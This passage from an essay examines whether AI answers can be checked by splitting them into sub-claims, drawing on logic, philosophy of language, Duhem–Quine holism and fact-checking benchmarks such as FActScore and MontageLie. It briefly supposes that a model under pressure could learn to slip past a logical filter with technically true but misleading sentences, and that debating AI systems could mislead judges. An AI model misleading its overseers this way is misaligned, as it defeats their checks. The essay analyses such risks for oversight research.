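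Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed similar games in Germany. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives rules under which the challenger again picks the instance of "all" and the defender the instance of "some". But in Hintikka's game the winner depends on the facts once the players reach a simple claim, while in Lorenzen's a player loses by running out of permitted moves. The idea may be much older. Mathieu Marion and Rückert (2016), in *Aristotle on Universal Quantification*, use Lorenzen's games to interpret a rule in Aristotle's *Topics* that lets a debater whose opponent has granted many instances of a general claim ask the opponent to accept the claim or produce an exception.

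In the hospital's assessment, the disputed claim is "every serious risk is on this list". The challenger says that the system gives parents adult doses for small children. The defender must then find this risk on the list or argue that it is not serious. A judge who checked only the ten listed items would never have considered it. If the claim were only that the system carries some serious risk, one true item on the list would be enough to prove it.

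But a defender who wins one round has not proved the general claim. In Hintikka's game, a sentence is true if the defender has a winning strategy, a way to win whatever the challenger chooses. A challenger who names a trivial risk may lose even though the list has a serious gap. Hintikka pictured the challenger as a hostile Nature trying to keep the defender from finding the right object. The encyclopedia calls this unconvincing because Nature's motives don't affect whether a sentence is true.

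When two AI systems debate, the judge sees only the challenges that one of them thought of and had a reason to make. How much a win for the defender shows therefore depends on how capable and motivated the challenger is. If both systems are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same risk, just as AI judges often make the same mistakes.

### What the Tortoise would not accept

An incomplete list can be repaired by adding the missing item, but this does not work for a missing inference. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined the two runners discussing a proof from Euclid:

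- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third line.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant this further claim:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

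The Tortoise grants C and still does not accept Z. Achilles says that Z follows from A, B and C, so the Tortoise has him write that down as well:

- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D, and the same thing happens again. When the narrator returns months later, the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise reckons they have written down a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

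The usual answer is that Achilles should never have written down C. A rule of inference permits a person to move from some statements to another, and it is not one more statement to move from. Pavese (2021), in *Lewis Carroll’s regress and the presuppositional structure of arguments*, traces this answer back to Russell, who in 1903 distinguished "therefore" from "implies". The philosopher Michael Dummett made the same distinction with two examples:

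- P. If P then Q. Therefore, Q.
- If P and if P then Q, then Q.

Anyone who gives the argument "P, therefore Q" asserts Q, but a person can accept the single conditional statement "If P, then Q" without believing either P or Q.

Pavese considers this answer correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what following a rule involves. If it only means being disposed to reason in line with the rule, we still don't know how anyone manages to do so. If it means being guided by a grasp of the rule, applying the general rule to a particular case may take another inference, and the regress will start again. She proposes that a person who says "therefore" takes for granted that the conclusion follows, and does not assert this as a premise. As for what justifies such a step, she sides with philosophers who think that people can be justified in believing that some conclusions follow without inferring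 this from anything else.

Suppose the hospital's assessment now includes the eleventh risk, with a measure to control each one, and ends with "so the system is safe to use". A supervisor could add a twelfth sub-claim, that the system is safe if the other eleven are true. This is worth doing, since a judge may find the claim false, perhaps because two of the measures interfere with each other, and the supervisor can include the claim's uncertainty in Adams's sum. But when all twelve have passed, someone still has to conclude that the system is safe. Adding a thirteenth sub-claim, that the first twelve are enough, would repeat Achilles' mistake.

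Every method of checking by parts therefore needs a step in which a person or a program draws the conclusion. FActScore has no such step, so a reader who takes a score of 95% to mean that an answer is safe to follow draws that conclusion without any check.

Deciding whether the leaves establish the answer is also harder to divide among judges than judging the leaves themselves. Different judges can each take one leaf, but whoever makes this decision has to consider the leaves together. Breaking a long inference into shorter ones makes each easier to assess, but judges still have to assess each one as an inference.

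### Proofs in which a program checks every step

Mathematicians can now have a computer check every inference in a proof. In a proof checker such as Lean, a small core program contains the rules of inference and accepts a step only if one of them allows it. The program applies the rules directly and doesn't need their validity as a premise, so Carroll's regress never starts.

Some theorems state that a list is complete, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and simple groups are those that cannot be broken down into smaller groups. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. One early part, the Feit–Thompson theorem of 1963, shows that a simple group with an odd number of elements must belong to the simplest of the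 infinite families. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of that theorem after six years of work.

The human proof of the full classification was once incomplete in the way that worried Russell. In 1983 the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof was finished, but one large case had no published proof until 2004. A reader could have checked every published page without finding a false statement about that case. A proof checker would have rejected the final step, because the argument did not cover every possibility. A checker can do this without contradicting Russell's claim that general conclusions need general premises, because the definitions and axioms of mathematics are already general.

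People still have to read the theorem's statement, its definitions and the axioms the proof assumes. A proof checker can establish that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition matches what its author meant. Russell pointed out that if there were no Greeks, "all Greeks are men" and "no Greeks are men" would both be true. Similarly, if a mistake in the definition of "finite simple group" meant that nothing could satisfy it, the classification theorem would be trivially true and a proof checker would accept the proof. One safeguard is to prove that some familiar groups satisfy the definition. Reading the definitions is far less work than reading 15,000 pages of proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

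Deciding what to prove is harder with software. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its written specification. The work took about 20 person-years, and people still had to judge whether the specification described the right behavior.

Suppose a proof shows that single-threaded programs (those that do one thing at a time) built from a particular software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers far more inputs than anyone could test. It does not cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. An engineer who relies on the proof has to decide whether its conditions cover the intended use. The engineer also has to decide whether the list of proved properties omits one that matters, and cannot learn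 this from proofs of the listed properties.

The hospital can be less sure than the mathematicians that its list is complete. The mathematicians could prove their list complete because the definition of a finite simple group settles what the list has to contain. "Serious risk to a patient" has no definition that precise. The hospital can only have capable people and models look for an eleventh risk, and judge from how hard they looked whether any others are likely to remain.

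## Whether a claim keeps its meaning on its own

Even if the hospital's list of risks is complete and its conclusion follows, checking the list item by item can go wrong when an item means something different on its own. In the answer about the knee, for example, a judge cannot understand "Paracetamol does neither" without the sentence before it. Other cases are harder to notice because the isolated claim looks clear.

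Philosophers have made at least three claims about meaning and context, and people often run them together:

- A word has a meaning only in a sentence. This is Gottlob Frege's context principle.
- A sentence has a meaning only as part of a language. This is meaning holism.
- What a sentence says varies with the occasion on which someone uses it. Charles Travis defends this view, following the later Wittgenstein.

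Frege's principle is compatible with atomism. Frege, a German logician, made it a rule in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) to ask what a word means only in the context of a sentence. Anyone who asks what "four" stands for by itself is likely to end up describing a mental picture, so it is better to ask what the word contributes to "The table has four legs". Wittgenstein kept the principle in the *Tractatus*, where a name has meaning only within a proposition. People who check AI answers can accept it too, since a splitter gives the judge whole sentences.

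### The argument for meaning holism

Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) contrasts it with two rivals. One is atomism about meaning, a separate doctrine from logical atomism, in which each word's meaning is independent of every other word's. The other is molecularism, in which a word's meaning depends on those of a few other words, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die".

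The standard argument for holism concerns the inferences people make with a word, such as the step from "that is a squirrel" to "that is an animal":

1. Some of these inferences are part of the word's meaning.
2. If some of them are, all of them are.
3. So all of them are part of its meaning.

On this argument, changing the meaning of one word ends up changing the meanings of the others, because "squirrel" is linked to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia".

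Atomists deny the first step. On their usual account, "cat" means cats because cats cause people to use the word, and what anyone believes about cats doesn't affect its meaning. But this makes mistakes hard to explain. If small dogs also cause people to say "cat" on dark nights, an atomist has to explain why the word doesn't mean "cat or small dog on a dark night". The account also explains little about words like "of" and "unless", which no object causes people to say.

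Molecularists deny the second step. They might say that "squirrels are animals" is part of the meaning of "squirrel" but "squirrels live in London parks" is not. Drawing this line in general is difficult because it requires distinguishing sentences that are true because of what their words mean from sentences that are true because of how the world is, and Quine attacked this distinction in 1951. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have since become more hopeful about drawing it, though every proposal is still controversial.

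To prove holism, it is not enough to refute both rivals; the holist must also show that every difference in use makes a difference in meaning. Even if whatever fixes the meaning of one word is closely connected with whatever fixes the meanings of the others, many different patterns of use might still produce the same meanings, just as many different sets of votes can elect the same candidate.

That premise has a strange result. If a doctor believes that paracetamol is safe with warfarin for any length of time and a pharmacist doesn't, they mean different things by "paracetamol", so the pharmacist isn't contradicting the doctor. Some holists reply that the two meanings are similar enough. Their critics answer that two people can share most of their beliefs about a drug only if they already mean the same things by "tablet", "dose" and "blood". Other holists say that only the beliefs relevant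 to a conversation count. Others say that words also have a second kind of meaning, roughly what they refer to, which people with different beliefs can share. On this view, the doctor and the pharmacist are talking about the same drug, and one of them is wrong.

A supervisor needs some such reply to meaning holism whether or not anyone splits the answer, because without one no judge could reject anything someone else wrote, even after reading the whole text. Meaning holism is therefore no special objection to checking in parts. A judge who rules on a single sub-claim still knows the whole language. But splitting does remove the surrounding text and the occasion for which the claim was written, and both matter to Travis.

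### Pia's leaves

In Travis's best-known example, Pia has a Japanese maple with russet leaves. She thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them and says, "The leaves are green now." This is true. Then a botanist studying the chemistry of green leaves phones to ask for some. Pia says the leaves on her tree are green and offers them, but this time her claim that they are green is false.

The leaves are in the same condition both times, and "leaves" and "green" have their ordinary English meanings. Travis concludes that whether someone speaks truly in uttering a sentence depends on the purpose of the conversation as well as on the sentence's meaning and the state of the things it describes. He thinks this is true of language in general. The philosopher Nat Hansen lists other cases from Travis, involving soot-covered kettles and ties made of cooked linguine, and notes that the painted leaves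 have their own literature.

Some linguists think the example shows only that "green" has more than one meaning. Kennedy and McNally (2010), in *Color, context, and compositionality*, argue that colour adjectives have one sense that comes in degrees, so that one thing can be greener than another, and one that does not. What is measured in the first sense can also vary. If they are right, Pia used an ambiguous word, and "bank" would cause the same kind of trouble. Critics have since found colour examples that this analysis cannot handle without changes.

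It is also uncertain how widely people share Travis's judgements. *The Context-Sensitivity of Color Adjectives and Folk Intuitions* reports two experiments that found some of the effects his view predicts, but concludes that it is disputable whether they strongly support it.

The immediate problem for a judge is the same on either account. Suppose the botanist had asked an AI model where to find green leaves, and it had recommended Pia's tree because "its leaves are green". A judge who receives only those four words and a photograph will pass them, but one who also sees the question will not.

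The accounts differ on how far rewriting can help. If "green" is merely ambiguous, a splitter can fix the claim by choosing the right sense and writing "its leaves contain green pigment of their own". If Travis is right, the new sentence will also have several readings. For example, a leaf with one green vein might count for a geneticist but be useless to a chemist. No rewrite would then be safe on every possible occasion, but a checker only needs one that excludes the misreadings its judge might actually make with the evidence at hand.

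### Claims that stand alone

Decontextualisation tries to make a sub-claim clear on its own by adding the context it lost. The simplest form replaces "she" with a name, but more than one person may have that name. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of an AI answer that says Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A judge who looks up "Ann Jansson was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships" may find an article about another Ann Jansson and pass the claim.

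One could add that she is the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF. Nobody could then confuse her with anyone else, but the claim would be harder to support, because an article about the right woman that omits her date of birth would no longer confirm all of it. If the judge rejects the claim, the supervisor can't tell whether the problem is the medal or the date of birth.

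Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two conditions. The rewritten claim must mean on its own what the original meant in the answer, and among the rewrites that do this, it should be the one that the most documents would support. "The Swedish footballer Ann Jansson" is better than the version with the birthday. They call the result a molecular fact because they think atomic facts are often too small.

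They tested several ways of rewriting on 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name with somebody else. The judge, a small fact-checking model, had to give the same verdict as a human annotator and base it on the article about the right person:

| Form of the claim | Correct overall | Correct on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sub-claim | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
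| SAFE's rewriting prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| Plain rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

All the rewrites helped, and the plain prompt, which asks only for context to be added, had the best overall figure. But when Gunjal and Durrett read 25 claims from each method, they found that 56% of the plain prompt's rewrites contained more information than they needed and that 76% of SAFE's were still ambiguous. They found neither problem in 52% of the molecular facts. The judge still got most of the unsupported claims wrong, whichever method was used to rewrite them.

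The extra words also make it unclear what the judge should check. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema", from an imagined biography of Quentin Tarantino. The sub-claim "He was a director" is true of Tarantino, but the rewritten version, "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", is false because it brings in an error from elsewhere in the sentence. *DnDScore* therefore shows the judge both versions and asks for a verdict on the short one only.

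They tested this on biographies by twelve language models, keeping the text of the biographies the same throughout. The score, which is the share of sub-claims that the judge accepted, averaged 33.0% when they gave the judge bare sub-claims and 46.0% when they gave it rewritten ones. It averaged 61.5% when they rewrote each sentence before splitting it and gave the judge the rewritten sentence next to each part. These scores do not show which procedure is the most accurate, but they do show that the treatment of context can change a score by much more than the two or three points that separated most of the splitting methods in the previous comparison of this kind.

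Newer systems still face a conflict between making claims small and making them self-contained. The sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" contains one number and two conditions on it. Liu and colleagues show that a system called RefChecker extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as a separate claim. A judge might reject that claim if the source counts the overseas departments. VeriScore keeps the conditions with the number. On long answers about a range of subjects, one AI judge found that 98.0% of VeriScore's claims could stand alone, compared with 95.4% for Liu and colleagues' own system and 91.3% for RefChecker. But VeriScore sometimes added context that was not in the original text, and 97.0% of its claims followed from the text, compared with 98.5% for Liu and colleagues' system.

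Some sentences may resist every rewrite, and for these the splitter built by Magomere and colleagues can return the verdict "Cannot be decontextualized".

### What rewriting does not restore

A claim can name everyone and everything it is about and still be too imprecise to check. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, give the example "unemployment is falling". Whether this is true depends on the period, the people counted, the measure of unemployment, and the revision of the official figures used. When current systems decontextualise a claim, they settle what its words refer to but leave these details unspecified. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim preserves the conditions under which it is true. They suggest stating such a criterion in a formal logic of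 ordinary sentences and testing existing splitters against it.

Rewriting a claim can also remove information that a reader needs, such as its source. If a neighbour told Pia that the paint was harmless, and an AI system notes for later use only that the paint is harmless, the note states hearsay as fact. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies this kind of change in the notes that AI systems keep as memory. A human labeller marked 20 notes from a real system as likely to mislead a later reader. An AI judge with the same instructions missed 14 of them. Its explanations were that the notes preserved the core fact, which was true, but the notes left out the source. A larger model did somewhat better, and a different prompt might have helped.

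Giving the judge more context also has risks. In *MisleadQA* (2026), six models each answered multiple-choice questions that they had already got right unaided, but this time they also saw a true statement that did not apply to the case. On average, the statement led them to choose the wrong answer it suggested on 29% of the questions. One model, OLMo-2-13B, did so on 73%, and the others on 16% to 26%. A judge of the answer about the knee could make the same mistake if it were told that healthy adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day. That is true, but it is not evidence of what regular use does to a patient on warfarin.

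### True statements in a misleading order

A text can convey something that none of its sentences states. Suppose Mike was violent towards Amy, she left him, and she later went out with John. A writer who mentions first that Amy went out with John, and then that Mike was violent, suggests that she provoked the violence. Each statement is true, so a judge who checks them one at a time will pass them all.

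Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from cases like this. It has 1,303 sets of texts about the plots of books and television series. Each set contains accurate summaries and misleading ones that report the same events in an order that implies a false story. A checker scores every summary, and the researchers use AUC-ROC to measure how well the scores separate the two kinds. AUC-ROC is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen accurate summary scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, so guessing gives 50.

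| Checker | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| FActScore, judging atomic facts | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, judging sentences | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, judging the whole text | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, judging facts and their order | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, although it used the same model, GPT-4o mini, as the whole-text judge. The whole-text judge was not good either, scoring only 58.57 on the most subtle of the four difficulty levels.

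The two weak results have different causes. GPT-4o mini, the strongest commercial model in the test, dates from July 2024, so current models may well do much better with the whole text, though there appear to be no published results for them. A better judge would hardly improve FActScore's result, because even a perfect judge that checks facts separately would give both kinds of summary a full score.

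DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues designed, makes the order into something to check. It separates events from facts that have no place in a sequence, such as someone's profession, and computes

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of the other facts that it supports, and α is the proportion of all the facts that are events. O is the share of pairs of events that the text puts in the right order. In a story with four events there are six pairs. If a text puts the last event first, three of them are reversed and O is 0.5. When every fact is a true event, the total is also 0.5, while FActScore would give 1.

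So sub-claims can express the order of events, as in "Mike was violent before Amy went out with John", which answers the objection that splitting must lose it. A splitter that looks for facts inside each sentence won't produce such a sub-claim. By adding the order, DoveScore gains almost 15 points over FActScore with the same underlying model.

A checker that splits a story's order of events into pairs may be limited by how well the model reads. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how the events in a story were related in time. A model could answer wrongly because it misread the text, or because it read correctly that the quarrel came before the letter and the letter before the wedding but failed to conclude that the quarrel came before the wedding. The second kind of mistake was rare. For events at least two sentences apart, the models had the premises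 they needed in at most 4.4% of the cases they got wrong. Splitting the order into pairs therefore removes inferences the model can already make but requires more of the reading it does badly.

### What readers take a sentence to imply

Order matters in stories because "and" in English, unlike "and" in logic, can suggest sequence and cause. In logic, "p and q" is equivalent to "q and p", but the sentence "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests that the fight came first and led to the decision. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) use this example in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* to argue that a true claim, or one that follows from true premises, can still mislead.

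Their target is fact-checking software that translates a claim into logical formulas and accepts it if it follows from facts already established. Suppose the only established fact is that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. In logic, each of these follows from it:

- Tariffs for France or some other European countries will go up by 10%.
- It is possible that tariffs for France will go up by 10%.
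- If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will go up by 10%.

Readers will take the first sentence to mean that other countries may be affected, the second that the increase is uncertain, and the third that a fall in interest rates would prevent it. The established fact supports none of these readings, but the software would accept all three sentences.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. Many follow Paul Grice, who distinguished what a speaker says from what they imply by saying it in that way. On his account, the sentence about Marilyn is true whichever event came first, though it may be misleading. Followers of Travis are more willing to call it false on most occasions. On either description, a patient or an investor who acts on the wrong impression suffers the same harm, so a check that looks only for literal falsehoods is too narrow for them.

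Chan and colleagues propose that a language model should list the conclusions readers are likely to draw, and that the software should check those too. They think models suit this job because models tend to make the same logically invalid inferences as people, and they warn that training a model to follow formal logic strictly could weaken this ability. To the objection that people who want to deceive would lie outright, they answer that a model under pressure to get past a logical filter could learn to mislead with technically sound sentences. To the objection that the software could show its reasoning and let the user decide, they answer that most users would not read it.

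No experiment has tested the proposal. A list of implications, like any list of sub-claims, can be incomplete or padded, and the proposed score is again the share of implications that pass.

Kekatos and colleagues accept the argument as a limit on formal methods. They add that a way of splitting claims could preserve truth and still change what readers infer. They think the objection is weaker for arithmetical claims. VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings with a logic solver, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. "Revenue rose by 12%" leaves less room for suggestion than a story about a breakup, although a writer can still choose a flattering year for the comparison.

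### Working without the rest of the text

Factored cognition tests these worries in practice, because it depends on people or models who see only a small part of a task. In an experiment that Ought published in 2020, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The method caught some false claims because the arguments for them contained a step that looked implausible even on its own. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. Ought expected better results from longer arguments, more kinds of evidence and clearer instructions.

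Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried the approach on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People could train it without reading the books, since they only had to compare each summary with the passage or summaries it was based on. Readers who knew the books rated about 5% of the book summaries as highly as a typical summary by a person. The others tended to lack coherence and read more like lists of events than accounts of a plot.

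One error that Wu and colleagues describe resembles Travis's examples. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. GPT-3, which was given too little of the chapter to show this, reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also note that nobody can tell from an early chapter of a detective story which details will matter, so the worker who summarises it may leave out the clue. Current models, unlike GPT-3, can take in an entire novel at once, but GPT-3's reading of the passage was reasonable, and a more capable reader given the same few paragraphs might make the same mistake.

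A comparison from 2026 suggests that isolation still has a cost for strong models. Liu and colleagues gave models short, difficult claims together with the evidence needed to judge them, and measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections:

| Method | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the whole claim | 87.59 | 86.22 |
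| Liu and colleagues' splitter | 83.46 | 85.91 |
| VeriScore | 82.53 | 83.63 |
| RefChecker | 81.49 | 81.11 |

Judging the whole claim gave the best result with both models. RefChecker, which cuts claims into the smallest pieces, did worst. Liu and colleagues' splitter did worse than the whole-claim judge mainly because its judge rejected true claims, since one rejected part was enough to fail a claim. The test favoured the whole-claim judge, though, because the claims were short and nobody had to search for evidence, a task where small claims may help most. Some of the apparent errors also turned out to be mistakes in the answer key.

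The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a more general criticism in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022). He thinks that people are bad at dividing hard problems among workers who know little about the whole, and that large organisations provide plenty of evidence of this. Finding parts that hardly affect each other takes much of the understanding needed to solve the problem. If he is right, whoever makes the first division in factored cognition already needs the ability that the method is supposed to build up from work on the smaller parts.

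Christiano and colleagues can reply that amplification only needs several copies of the model to do slightly better than one, an advantage that training then increases, and that the model learns to split questions better as it trains. This reply depends on future splits being better, and the film reviews and the novels give little reason to expect that. Checking allows a better reply, because the answer already exists and the splitter can read all of it before dividing it. The splitter can then write the order of events or the botanist's purpose into the sub-claims. This weakens Wentworth's point about needing to understand the whole, although a splitter that misunderstands the answer will still write the wrong sub-claims.

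The judge can also see more than the sub-claim it is checking. Ought's participants saw a single step because the experiment tested how much people can do with very little context. A model with a long context window can read the question, the answer and the source, and still give a verdict on one sub-claim at a time, as the judge in *DnDScore* does on a smaller scale. This restores most of the context that splitting removes. But it gives the supervisor less protection, because a judge who reads the whole answer is also exposed to anything in it that is persuasive, irrelevant or designed to mislead.

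## Whether a claim can be tested on its own

A judge can understand a sub-claim and still be unable to test it by itself. Someone who looks up a birth date in an encyclopedia assumes that the encyclopedia is reliable and that the article is about the right person. If the article gives a different date, either the sub-claim is false or one of these assumptions is. Evidential holism is the view that evidence always bears on groups of claims in this way, never on a single claim. It is separate from meaning holism, because a sentence could have a definite meaning of its own and still be testable only together with other sentences.

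The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the classic argument in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book he published in 1906. He limited it to physics.

### A photographic plate without bands

People often describe a failed experiment as if it were a proof by contradiction: assume the hypothesis, derive something false, reject the hypothesis. Duhem objected that the physicist always derives the prediction from more than the hypothesis. The rest consists of auxiliary assumptions, which are background claims about such things as instruments and the absence of outside influences. If H is the hypothesis, A the auxiliary assumptions and O the predicted observation, the argument runs:

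1. H and A together imply O, but H alone does not.
2. The experiment shows that O is false.
3. So H and A are not both true.
4. Either H is false, or something in A is false, or both. The experiment does not settle which.

Duhem's main example concerns polarised light, in which the vibrations all lie in one direction. F. E. Neumann had assumed that these vibrations are parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a suitably polarised beam striking a glass plate at 45 degrees should interfere with its own reflection and produce alternating dark and light bands. He found no bands in his experiment and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

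But Wiener had also assumed that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the vibration's average kinetic energy measures the light's brightness, and that a photographic coating darkens according to that brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that one can keep Neumann's hypothesis by giving up the second assumption. If brightness depends instead on the energy stored in the medium as the vibration deforms it, the vibrations can be parallel to the plane of polarisation, as Neumann said, and the bands would still be missing.

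Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory is in the position of a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one.

He did not think this of every scientist. A physiologist may believe that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement and the back roots carry sensation. To test this, the physiologist cuts a front root and sees whether part of the body stops moving but can still feel. Reading a thermometer still relies on some physics, but the physiologist can leave that physics to the physicists.

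Duhem also set aside what he called experiments of application. Someone who wants to light a bulb relies on electrical theory to measure the battery's voltage, but isn't testing the theory. Much checking of AI answers is similar. A judge who looks up a date in an encyclopedia relies on the encyclopedia without trying to test it. This becomes a problem only if the result is surprising enough to cast doubt on the encyclopedia as well as the answer.

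### Refuting one of two rivals

An experiment does not necessarily decide between two hypotheses, even when they predict different results. Newton's followers took light to be a stream of particles, and their theory predicted that light travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory predicted the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, regarded such a result as proof that light is a wave.

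Duhem saw two gaps in this reasoning. First, Foucault had refuted a whole system of optics, including Newton's assumptions about how matter attracts the particles, so a physicist could have built another particle theory that fitted the result. Second, even if light is not a stream of particles, it need not be a wave in a mechanical medium. James Clerk Maxwell later described it as an electrical disturbance. To prove a hypothesis by eliminating its rivals, a physicist needs a complete list of them and can never be sure of having one.

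The second gap matters when two AI systems debate rival answers. If one system shows that the other's answer is false, this proves its own answer only if one of the two had to be right. A judge who must pick a winner may forget that both answers can be wrong.

Scientists do settle such disputes. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory for years by adding one correction after another, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although logic did not compel him to. Duhem attributed such decisions to "good sense", a judgement about when further repairs to a theory have become unreasonable. A supervisor could hardly give this to a judge as a method. Donald Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, points out that Duhem chose the wrong side in almost every scientific controversy he joined, rejecting atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

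### The whole of science

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine (1951) extended holism from physics to all beliefs. One of his two targets was reductionism, the belief that each meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms for immediate experience. In a milder form, the belief is only that each statement has its own range of experiences that would make it more likely and another range that would make it less likely. Quine credited Russell with an important step, because Russell's method of analysis compares whole statements rather than single words with experience, but he thought the whole statement was still too small a unit. (In a later edition he gave the credit to Frege.)

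Quine's argument draws on the most serious attempt to carry out reductionism. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap tried to define the vocabulary of science using only logic and a small basis in experience. To describe the physical world, he proposed assigning qualities such as colours to points in space and time, in whatever way made the world as simple and slow to change as experience allows. Quine saw that this rule doesn't translate "this quality is at this point" into experiences. Whether to accept the statement depends on how well it fits with the qualities assigned to all the other points, and new experience may lead to changes at any point.

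Quine concluded that our statements about the external world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", which he took to be the whole of science, including logic and mathematics. When a prediction fails, we have to change something, but we have many choices about what to change. Quine wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. In an extreme case, we could claim to have hallucinated or amend the laws of logic. He also held that no statement is safe from revision.

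People often speak of "the Duhem–Quine thesis", but Gillies argues that the two men held different views:

| | Duhem | Quine in 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that nobody can test alone | Hypotheses in physics | All statements, including those of logic and mathematics |
| Size of the group under test | The theories used in the experiment | The whole of science |
| Guide to what to change | Good sense | Simplicity, and changing as little as possible |

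Gillies prefers Duhem's view that a test involves a limited group of claims rather than all of our knowledge. In the 1840s, Uranus was not in the position calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier had used many assumptions to calculate its orbit, but the claim that bees make honey from nectar was not one of them, and nobody would have thought of revising it. On the first row of the table, Gillies draws on both Duhem and Quine. He thinks that physics contains some claims that can fail alone, and that other sciences, and even logic and mathematics, contain high-level claims that cannot.

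Quine's version is less of a threat to decomposition-based oversight than it seems. If only science as a whole can be tested against evidence, a judge cannot test a sub-claim, but a judge cannot test the complete answer either, since it is also much smaller than science. Splitting the answer therefore makes nothing worse. Duhem's more modest version, in which hypotheses are tested in groups, poses a real difficulty because such a group may be about the size of an AI answer. Splitting the answer can then send a hypothesis to one judge and the assumptions needed to test it to another.

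### Replies to holism

Some hypotheses appear to be refutable alone. Kepler's first law states that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. If an astronomer records many positions of a planet and they lie on no such ellipse, Gillies considers the law refuted, and he thinks Snell's law about how light bends as it enters glass can be refuted in the same way. The astronomer still relies on the telescope and on a method of calculating positions from a moving earth, as a follower of Duhem would point out, but can check these assumptions without mentioning ellipses. Newton's first law, that a body free of outside forces keeps a constant velocity, does not appear to be refutable alone, because anyone who finds a body speeding up can suppose, as Poincaré noted, that unseen molecules are pushing it.

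Another reply accepts that the fault could lie anywhere but denies that every hypothesis can therefore be saved. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1962 that saving a hypothesis takes new auxiliary assumptions that, together with it, predict what actually happened. Duhem's argument does not guarantee that such assumptions exist. For example, the hypothesis that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans conflicts with the fact that people drink it and stay well. One could keep the wording by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic, but that would be a different hypothesis. According to Sander Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Quine answered in a letter that his thesis was "probably trivial" and that he had never offered it as interesting in itself. Larry Laudan makes a similar complaint about the wider doctrine that evidence never settles which theory to accept. He argues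 that the dramatic versions are false and only harmless ones are true.

The same demand is useful in checking AI answers. Suppose a judge finds a different birth date in the encyclopedia, and the AI system defends its answer by saying that the article is about another man of the same name. The judge can treat this new auxiliary assumption as a further sub-claim and ask for evidence. A defender who has to support each new assumption with evidence will usually run out of assumptions that could save the answer.

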